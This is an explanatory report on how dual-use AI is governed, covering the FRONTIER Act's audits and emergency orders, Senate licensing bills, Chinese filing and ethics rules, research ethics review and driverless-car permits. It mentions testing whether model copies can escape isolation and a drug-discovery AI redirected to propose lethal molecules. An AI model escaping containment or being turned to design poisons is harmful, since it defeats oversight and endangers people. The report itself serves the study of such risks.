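The most detailed American proposal began as the draft "Great American AI Act", which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. They then split the 269-page draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte introduced the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan as a cosponsor.

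The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties increase with the developer's size, which the bill measures over three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
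| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework, registration, a yearly audit and quarterly reports on internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by an independent verification organisation at least every six months |

A developer has to meet both tests to count as large. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and spent it all on training, but had sold nothing yet, would stay in the first row. It wouldn't have to publish a report until it released a model, and it wouldn't have to report regularly to the government on how its own staff used the model. This exemption is odd because outsiders know least about companies that keep powerful models to themselves.

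The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If a dangerous ability became cheap enough for smaller developers to produce, only Congress could extend the law to them.

### Licensing the people who check

Large developers would face an audit, and very large ones would also face an assessment by a verification organisation. The auditor would check whether the company has kept the promises in its framework, and the verification organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose the flaw-finder's developer promises to test every three months whether copies of the model can escape from their isolated environment. The auditor would look for records of the tests, while the verification organisation could object that a model this capable needs testing every week.

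Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave that second judgment to the government, while the FRONTIER Act would give it to licensed private organisations. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences.

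Each developer would hire its own verification organisation. The bill bans the yearly auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the audit's result. For verification organisations, it leaves the details to regulations, which must at least cover conflicts of interest and require the organisations to disclose their funding sources. Because there would be only a handful of very large developers, losing one client could ruin a verifier. ARI's proposals for a shared fund and a cap on a verifier's revenue from any one developer would address this dependence more directly.

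The threat of losing its licence would give a verifier the opposite incentive. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier misled the government, departed from its plan in a way that seriously weakened its work, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. A verifier that suspected a problem would therefore have a strong reason to put it in writing.

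The bill removes another incentive by protecting licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection is defensible because few firms would risk bankruptcy to assess someone else's model. But a verifier that is merely careless would risk only its licence and reputation. Developers get no such protection, so they would still have a reason to want a competent assessment.

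The certification requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example of a model that thieves might steal, the expected harm was $1 billion, and $300 million of better security would have prevented $800 million of it. If the model's expected benefits were $2 billion, it would pass without the security, even though the security would prevent more harm than it costs. The Under Secretary could fix this by requiring such precautions in the minimum standards for frameworks.

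Assessment would also start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write the rules. Very large developers would then have to hire a licensed organisation within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence, and the first report could take another six months. The whole process could take about two years, even if the first licence were issued as soon as the rules were written. If no organisation ever qualified for a licence, developers would never have to hire one.

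### Emergency orders

A verification organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time. It could not stop a model by itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

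This procedure addresses several complaints about the export letter to Anthropic. The Secretary would have to explain what the developer could do to get the order lifted, notify Congress within three days and publish any final order, with secrets removed. The bill would also forbid every official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have prevented the letter, though, since Lutnick could have said he was acting against foreign military intelligence.

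Court review would still come late under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger seemed too urgent. The developer could ask for the evidence and a hearing, but the Commerce Department would hold the hearing itself and have 30 days to decide. No court could review the order until the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so similar controls under the Act could begin and end without a judge ever seeing the evidence.

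However, the Secretary would have to meet a fairly high standard, because the bill defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, asking Fable 5 to find and fix some flaws falls far short of that standard.

### State laws and the November revision

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. That would block the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. California's new register might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers. States could still regulate how people use AI.

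Companies want a single set of rules because complying with 50 would be expensive. For now, complying with the state laws probably costs little more than complying with one, because they are so similar. The companies' argument is stronger for laws that states haven't passed yet. CSIS, however, regards the states as useful testing grounds. If Congress had frozen state law in 2025, Illinois would not be about to test whether compulsory audits work.

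The June draft's limits on state law also divided people. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology industry groups among the draft's supporters, and the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the consumer group Public Citizen among the critics of those limits.

By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

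### Proposals to block a release

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing for AI in 2023. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training data on request. Those that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

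The developer would have to cooperate with the tests, but the bill doesn't say that the model has to pass them, and it gives officials no clear power to prevent a release even if they find something alarming. Officials would use the results to draft a permanent system of oversight for Congress to consider. This is a cautious approach to licensing because it lets the government learn how to test models before it has to decide which ones to refuse.

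The other proposal, a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, would let officials block certain models they judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing who would run the tests and how much power the government should have.

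Those details matter because a court might treat the release of a model as speech, and a general power to block "unsafe" models would be hard to defend.

Other proposals are further from becoming law. The AI Kill Switch Act would bring to Congress the shutdown idea that California rejected. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework relies on charters, which give a company permission to operate, like the charter a bank needs. A charter is therefore closer to licensing a developer than to approving a model.

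Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda. The new majority seems more willing to regulate, but it will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A bill based on disclosure and audits, which already has supporters in both parties, therefore has a better chance than one that lets officials refuse a release.

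### Permission before release in China

Since August 2023, China has required something close to approval for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means most public chatbots. The developer must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Developers generally wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

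A technical standard published in 2024 indicates what developers must show. They put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless but sensitive questions. Testing for both too little and too much refusal is a good idea that other regulators could borrow. For the flaw-finder, it would discourage a developer from blocking attackers in a way that also blocks the hospital's own security team.

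The pass marks suit the harms the Chinese government had in mind, which include political content, discrimination and infringements of people's rights. A chatbot that gives 100 bad answers in 1,000 may be tolerable if each does only a little damage, but the same pass mark would be useless for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one bad answer might be enough.

The Chinese rules also do not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A developer in China could train the successor to the flaw-finding model and let its own engineers use it for months before this review applied.

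## How does ethics review of AI research work, and what has it changed?

An ethics committee can examine an AI project before anyone trains a model, while most rules on releasing models apply later. But most AI projects never go before a committee. The best-known committees, the institutional review boards at American universities, exist to protect people who take part in research, and a typical AI project has no participants.

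### Why review boards see so little AI

Ethics review boards grew out of medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis go untreated for 40 years. The boards apply a federal rule that covers research on human subjects. In 1981 the rule defined a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. A 1991 revision kept that wording, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, and the current version is similar.

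A university team that trains a model on published code to find software flaws isn't studying human subjects. A team that trains a chatbot on public posts may not need a full review either, because the human-subjects rule exempts much research that uses publicly available information.

Even if a project has human subjects, the rule limits what the board may ask. Under section 46.111, the board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge expected from the research. It should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. Suppose the flaw-finder team pays 20 programmers to look for the same flaws as the model. The board would check that the programmers had consented and that the team would keep their results confidential. It wouldn't ask what a ransomware gang could do with the model. *Thorny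 Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language research, confirms that this is usual in machine learning, where boards review projects with human annotators or subjects but the wider effects on society rarely get reviewed.

Elisa Hurley, the director of PRIMR, an American association for people who work in research ethics, has asked whether it is time to revisit this restriction. One reader replied that boards could already consider social harm, because they have to weigh the importance of the knowledge, and knowledge that mostly hurts people has negative importance. This argument is clever but hard to reconcile with the rule's plain instruction. The same reader gave a good reason for keeping the restriction. Some review staff would regard research that supported gun control as harmful, and a board with the power to weigh long-range effects could block a study because its members disliked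 the likely policy.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, has suggested a smaller change. Its paper *The protection of non subjects from research harm* recommends that boards try to minimise risks to living people whom the research could harm, even if they aren't subjects. This would help if the team tested its flaw-finder on a working hospital network, where a mistake could hurt patients. It probably wouldn't cover harm done by a gang that used the published model a year later.

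For *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence Health*, Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021) interviewed 18 people working on AI and population health in Britain and Canada. The interviewees treated the ethics of their research as separate from its effects on society.

Several institutions have set up reviews that do cover those effects. These reviews differ mainly in when they take place and what the reviewers can withhold.

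| Review | When it happens | What the reviewers can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Before the grant money arrives | The grant, if the funding programme agrees |
| AI conferences | After the researchers have written the paper | Acceptance of the paper |
| EU research funding | Before the grant, with possible checks later | The grant |
| German committees on security-relevant research | Usually when a researcher asks for advice | Nothing directly |
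| Chinese ethics committees | Before the work starts | Permission to start |
| Company committees | Often before release | Whatever the company allows |

### Stanford's condition on grants

Researchers at Stanford University can't receive money from certain grant programmes until they have completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) designed the system and describe it in *Ethics and society review*. It began in 2020 with grants from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. *ESR*, a longer preprint (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), explains that they tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford needs no approval from a review board, but researchers are often looking for money.

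Applicants write a statement of at least a page that describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how their design will reduce those risks. This explanation became a requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first chooses the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one, usually one from a related field and one from a different field, such as philosophy or history. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel discusses the most worrying cases. It can approve a proposal or ask the applicants to respond. As a last resort, it can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

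In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16 of them. These were all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small "seed" grants. The panel sent three of the seed grants back more than once. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

It is hard to tell from that record whether the panel was persuasive or lenient. One team planned to analyse satellite images for environmental purposes. It admitted that authoritarian governments might use its models for mass surveillance, but argued that they could already collect better data. The panel replied that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but let the project through without requiring an answer. Another team was developing a sensor to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. After two rounds of discussion, the team promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper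 it published. That promise may influence other researchers, but it wouldn't bind a company that copied the sensor without the protections.

Some projects changed more substantially. One engineering team was studying how buildings affect people's well-being. After the panel reacted strongly, the team considered making privacy its main research question and well-being in buildings just one application.

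Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard back from 23 of the 35 projects. Of these respondents, 58% thought the review had influenced their design. Because so few responded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%, according to *Ethics and society review*. All the respondents would submit to the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required.

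Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could name something specific they had changed. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to affect their work, and five reported no change. The remaining researcher said the panel had raised a problem with data collection after the team had already collected the data.

These results have weaknesses, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few of them had applied to the programme because it included the review. The interviews also took place too early to show whether researchers kept their promises.

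The written record is better evidence that the panel noticed risks the applicants had missed. The panel raised new risks for 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 that it approved without asking for a response. Dual use was among its most common concerns. Identifying these risks makes people safer only if the researchers act on them.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of research, that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the AI institute's projects. In the first year, applicants had mentioned dual use in only 10 of 35 statements. The two figures use different categories, so they don't establish a trend. If there was an increase, projects may have become riskier as generative AI spread, or people may have got better at spotting misuse.

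The submission describes one case in which the review did more than change wording. A team wanted to build a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers realised that someone could use the program to find poisons. Hähnel cites a 2022 experiment that showed such misuse is possible. Scientists redirected an AI drug-discovery system to design weapons, and it proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours.

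The Stanford team promised to publicise the program's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged the researchers to do more, so they consulted officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the panel, which began developing guidance on the misuse of AI in medicine. This account comes from people who run the review, and they don't report what happened to the program.

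Stanford HAI wants the NSF to ask applicants about possible harms too. The NSF already requires a statement of "broader impacts", but researchers mostly use it to advertise the benefits of their work, according to *That's important, but* (2023). *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that applicants have little reason to do otherwise when funders' criteria refer only to public benefit. An applicant who discloses a risk when her competitors don't may lose the grant. Stanford reduces this problem by judging merit first and requiring every applicant to answer the same questions about risk.

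### Reviewing papers at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can reject a paper even if nobody reviewed the project beforehand. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to discuss how their work could affect society, including any harm it could do.

Several studies of this and similar requirements, summarised in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), found that researchers often opted out or wrote very little, treating the task as a formality. Those who wrote more tended to be optimistic, perhaps because they expected reviewers to judge what they wrote.

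In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and published ethics guidelines. Reviewers could refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted several papers that year on condition that the authors made changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. Such decisions were very rare, since the conference had received more than 9,000 submissions.

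Nishi and colleagues studied what happens to papers after they are turned down. They chose ICLR, another large conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Of the 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had been flagged for ethics by at least one reviewer, and 1,857 of those were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers searched for later versions of these 1,857 papers and found 446.

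They then compared each later version with the original complaint. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant. In another 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed the problem, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changed the methods or procedures that the reviewer objected to. Some of those authors removed people's identities from their data or added safety tests, and others obtained approval from an institutional review board.

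Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One author told Nishi and colleagues that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". But only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, so these comments may not be typical.

The 17% figure could overstate or understate the effect of flags. Some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. But the study leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, as well as about 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy the reviewers. Some flags were also presumably wrong. Usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the concern, and an author who ignores a mistaken objection has done nothing unethical.

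Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can examine any unresolved problem. This would take little effort and would make it harder for authors to wait for a more lenient reviewer. They also suggest requiring authors to submit their research plans for ethics review before submitting a full paper. That would help with data collection and experiments, but conferences would have to review many projects that never produced a paper.

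A more basic limit is that conference review happens after a dual-use model has been built. By the time reviewers read a paper about a flaw-finder, its developers may already have posted the model online. The American biosecurity board likewise reviewed the bird flu papers after the experiments were done.

### European funders

The European Union puts every project it funds through an ethics review, as *Thorny Roses* notes. Under Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, applicants fill in a questionnaire with a section on AI and answer separate questions about misuse. Experts can clear a proposal, refuse it, or clear it with conditions that become part of the grant contract. The European Commission can also check on a project later and end it if it proves ethically unacceptable.

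Despite these considerable powers, a project can pass the review and still be alarming. In 2016 the EU began funding iBorderCtrl, a project costing about €4.5 million, to test an automated lie detector for travellers. A computer-generated border guard would ask questions, and software would look for signs of deception in the traveller's face. Scientists doubted that such signs exist. A review can ensure that volunteers in such a trial have consented without settling whether any government should use the finished system.

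Outsiders also had trouble finding out how the EU had judged the project. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and later a member of the European Parliament, asked for its ethics and legal reports, but the agency in charge withheld many of them. In 2021 an EU court partly overturned that decision but let the agency keep some material secret to protect the companies' commercial interests. The public therefore can't fully judge what the review achieved.

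Germany has committees for security-relevant research, meaning research that others could misuse to cause serious harm. Its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, recommended them in 2014 after the dispute over the bird flu experiments. Many universities and research institutes have since set them up. These committees can review research on any subject, including AI, whereas biosafety committees mostly consider accidents with organisms.

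Researchers usually have to recognise that their own project might be dangerous and bring it to the committee, which gives an opinion. It may suggest a safer method or advise against publishing some of the results. The committees generally can't forbid a project, partly because the German constitution protects freedom of research. Their advice matters most when a funder or someone in authority wants to see it. The DFG, for example, asks applicants to address serious risks of misuse and may expect a committee's opinion. A researcher with other funding could ignore the advice unless her employer objected.

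This arrangement avoids some of the problems with the American policy on dangerous biology research because German researchers can ask for advice at little risk, but those who don't want advice may never ask for it.

### Mandatory review in China

China gives its ethics committees more power. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and investigators found that he had used a forged ethics certificate. The government then tightened its rules on research ethics. Since December 2023, national measures have required universities, companies and other organisations to have an ethics committee if they do ethically sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine or AI.

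China's measures cover research that has no human participants but might endanger health, the environment or public order. A Chinese committee can therefore consider effects that an American board must ignore. For projects involving algorithms, the Chinese committee checks whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and generally has 30 days to decide. Researchers may not start without its approval.

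Some projects also need a second review by experts appointed by the authorities. These include work on algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer opinion, and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. The committee checks on these projects, once approved, at least every six months instead of every twelve.

In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI. Under the draft, specialised centres could review projects for organisations without a suitable committee. This would help start-ups, which may not have seven qualified people to form a committee.

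On paper, this review is the broadest of those described here, and it applies to companies that fund their own research. It would cover a model that a company planned to use only internally, which China's rules on public chatbots do not. But a company's own committee usually reviews its projects, and outsiders have little evidence of how often such committees refuse anything. The list of projects that need a second review, by experts, also reflects the government's own concerns. It includes programs that might influence public opinion, while a program that finds software flaws might need only the committee's review.

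### One project, question by question

Suppose a university team wants to train a small model that finds flaws in hospital software, then publish the weights so any hospital can use it for free. The project has no human participants, so an American review board would probably return the application without reviewing it. But suppose the university also has a committee for dual-use research.

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that an ethics review committee should look at AI projects early, because AI is difficult to govern later. He recommends risk assessments at the start, checklists, and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before doing the work. Hähnel proposes classifying each way of misusing a project by whether the risk is direct or indirect, who would misuse the work, and who would suffer.

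**Is the risk direct or indirect?** A gang could use the model to find flaws in a hospital's software and break in. That is a direct risk, and the team can estimate it by testing the model on software with known flaws. Somebody could also use the model to help build a more specialised attack program. Hähnel calls this an indirect or higher-order risk, and thinks it is especially hard to contain because nobody knows in advance what people will build. The committee would largely have to guess at this risk.

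A hostile state would gain little from misusing the model because it probably has better tools already. A small gang without skilled programmers would gain much more. This is a reason to check users' identities, which might stop the gang but not the state. However, the team can't do that if it publishes the model's weights.

Attacks would mostly harm patients at hospitals that are slow to repair their software. Those hospitals would also benefit least from the free model, since many have nobody who could run it. So the project might help well-staffed hospitals and expose the others to more attacks. The committee could ask the team to run the model themselves and report the flaws to the software's makers, who could then fix them for every hospital.

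This last question changes the project more than the other two. It leads to a plan that keeps much of the benefit without giving the model to attackers. The drawbacks are that other scientists couldn't examine the model freely and that some software companies are slow to fix reported flaws.

Hähnel also considers the doctrine of double effect, a moral principle about actions that have both good and bad results. Such an action is permissible if its aim is good, the means are acceptable, the harm is not intended, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. The hospital team easily meets the first three conditions, as nearly any well-meaning researcher would. The decision therefore depends on the fourth, which requires weighing benefits against risks that nobody can measure well. Hähnel admits that the doctrine fits dual-use problems imperfectly, partly because those problems depend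 so much on probabilities.

Pre-registration could make that weighing more honest. Before training, the team might record that it will keep the weights private if the model finds more than 30% of the test flaws that existing free tools miss. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it in advance prevents the team from deciding after an impressive result that a higher limit would have been fine. Drug trials set their endpoints in advance for the same reason.

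The committee might then let the team train the model, provided the team tests only copies of hospital software and reports back with the results before publishing anything. Hähnel calls for continuous monitoring because long-term harms are almost impossible to predict. A committee of professors who meet once a month can't do much monitoring, but it can schedule a second review, which a conference that sees only the finished paper can't do.

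### Committees inside companies

A company would generally not need an ethics committee's approval to build the same flaw-finder in the United States. Ethics review inside companies has therefore been mostly voluntary, and companies have often set it up after a scandal.

In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds for a week, to test whether emotions spread from person to person. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study and analyse the results. Cornell decided that its review board didn't need to approve their part, because Facebook had carried out the experiment and held the data. After the results appeared in 2014 and caused an outcry, Facebook created an internal process for reviewing sensitive research.

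Microsoft's research division started an ethics review programme in 2013. It covers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. Bernstein and colleagues used it as a model for Stanford's own programme. They suggest that other companies could make review a condition of something researchers need, such as permission to hire.

Internal committees have sometimes turned down business. In 2021 Reuters reported that Google's cloud division had rejected a financial firm's proposal to use AI in deciding whom to lend to, because reviewers feared it would discriminate by race or gender. Google had also blocked features that claimed to read people's emotions, and IBM had refused a customer's request for an advanced facial recognition system. These refusals are better evidence that review affects decisions than published principles are, because the companies gave up possible sales. However,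 the accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't tell how many doubtful projects went ahead.

A company can also use internal review to protect its reputation. Google was developing large language models in late 2020 when it told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper about their dangers or take Google employees' names off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected to the process and lost her job, though Google maintained that she had resigned.

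In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and fairness. The council could only give advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council after nine days, before it had met, so its failure is little evidence of whether outside review works.

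### Who can delay a release?

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management, with the authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it harder for the company to quietly weaken the committee, because state officials could object. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings.

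In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. He declined to answer, citing confidentiality. A committee that has never delayed a release might still be useful, because developers might fix problems before it reviews their work, or it might approve whatever it is shown. The public can't tell which is true without some record of the committee's decisions, though that record could omit technical details and be published months later.

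A committee also needs people to bring it their projects. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important new models before either company released them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it, although the board had the authority to delay the test. Microsoft denied this when The New York Times asked in 2024, but later confirmed it.

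## How are robots and autonomous weapons reviewed before use?

Reviewers can physically inspect a robot. They can measure how hard a robot arm hits, watch a self-driving car on a closed track, or allow the car on a few streets before allowing it in several cities. If the car malfunctions, the police can take it off the road, but they can't withdraw an AI model that has already been published.

A robot's software is harder to review than its hardware because the maker can often replace the program overnight in every machine it has sold. A car that an official tested in March may drive differently in June, even if its hardware hasn't changed.

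### Driverless cars in California

A company that wants to offer driverless cars to the public in California must go through three stages, each with its own permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The table gives the mileage for ordinary cars under the current rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

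| Stage | Who is at the wheel | Testing required first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A safety driver who can take over | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Public service | Nobody | A further 50,000 miles without one |

A company must test heavy lorries for 500,000 miles at each stage. It must also prepare a safety case that covers the vehicle's hardware and software and how it runs its fleet. To charge passengers, it needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

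Driving 50,000 miles without a fatal crash is weak evidence that a car is safe. If a car drives n miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that its true rate of fatal crashes is below 3/n per mile. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than the average driver. The required mileage can expose a car that often brakes badly or gets stuck, but for rarer dangers the DMV depends on the safety case and on what happens after the launch.

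### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise run paid robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked for safety requirements first, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

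On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise told them it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing on 24 October. CBS News reported that Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

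The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that its cars weren't safe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV would have to hold it within 21 days of the request, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. To get its permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. This gave Cruise a clearer way to respond than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department restricted its models in 2026.

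Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The employees had also decided to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging. Cruise later admitted sending federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

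The permit allowed the DMV to stop Cruise's cars within a day of deciding to act. But by then 22 days had passed since the crash, largely because officials had relied on Cruise's account. Regulators who issue permits need their own way to investigate incidents, even those on public streets with witnesses and cameras.

Because Cruise could replace the software, the repair was also much faster than having mechanics replace a faulty part in each car. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars and changed the program that had made the car pull over.

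### The California rules in 2026

The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or ban its cars from driving in certain weather, without suspending the company or needing its agreement. Companies must also report events other than crashes, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. These reports could reveal a bad software update before it kills someone.

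Other changes cover emergencies and traffic violations. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

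These rules took about a year to write. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* dates the first public comment period to April 2025 and the last to February 2026. A driverless-car company can change its software many times in a year, so the DMV has good reason to regulate test mileage and reporting rather than the details of the software.

### Factory robots that learn

In the European Union, most machinery manufacturers assess their own products. The Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment for a short list of products. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

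Suppose a factory robot uses machine learning to get better at picking up parts, and stops when somebody breaks a light beam around it. The stopping system doesn't learn, so the learning software wouldn't by itself require an outside assessment. If the manufacturer replaces the beam with a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people, an outside body must assess that system. The rule depends on whether safety relies on what the machine has learned, which seems a better test than how advanced the machine is.

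The term "self-evolving" is less clear. A camera system might learn in the laboratory to recognise people, then stop learning before it is sold. A manufacturer could argue that this system no longer evolves and so needs no outside assessment. But it could fail to recognise a worker in an unusual coat, as could a system that was still learning.

The regulation also covers changes after the sale. Machines must keep a record of new versions of safety software for five years. A person who substantially modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned, and so creates a new hazard or increases a risk, can become subject to the manufacturer's legal duties. The original assessment covers any learning the manufacturer planned, so the assessor has to judge how the machine might behave later as well as how it behaves now. To make this easier, the regulation requires a self-evolving machine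 to stay within its defined task and movement space.

These assessments should start about 18 months before the AI Act's postponed rules for AI in products. They won't cover driverless cars or weapons because the Machinery Regulation excludes both.

### Legal review of weapons

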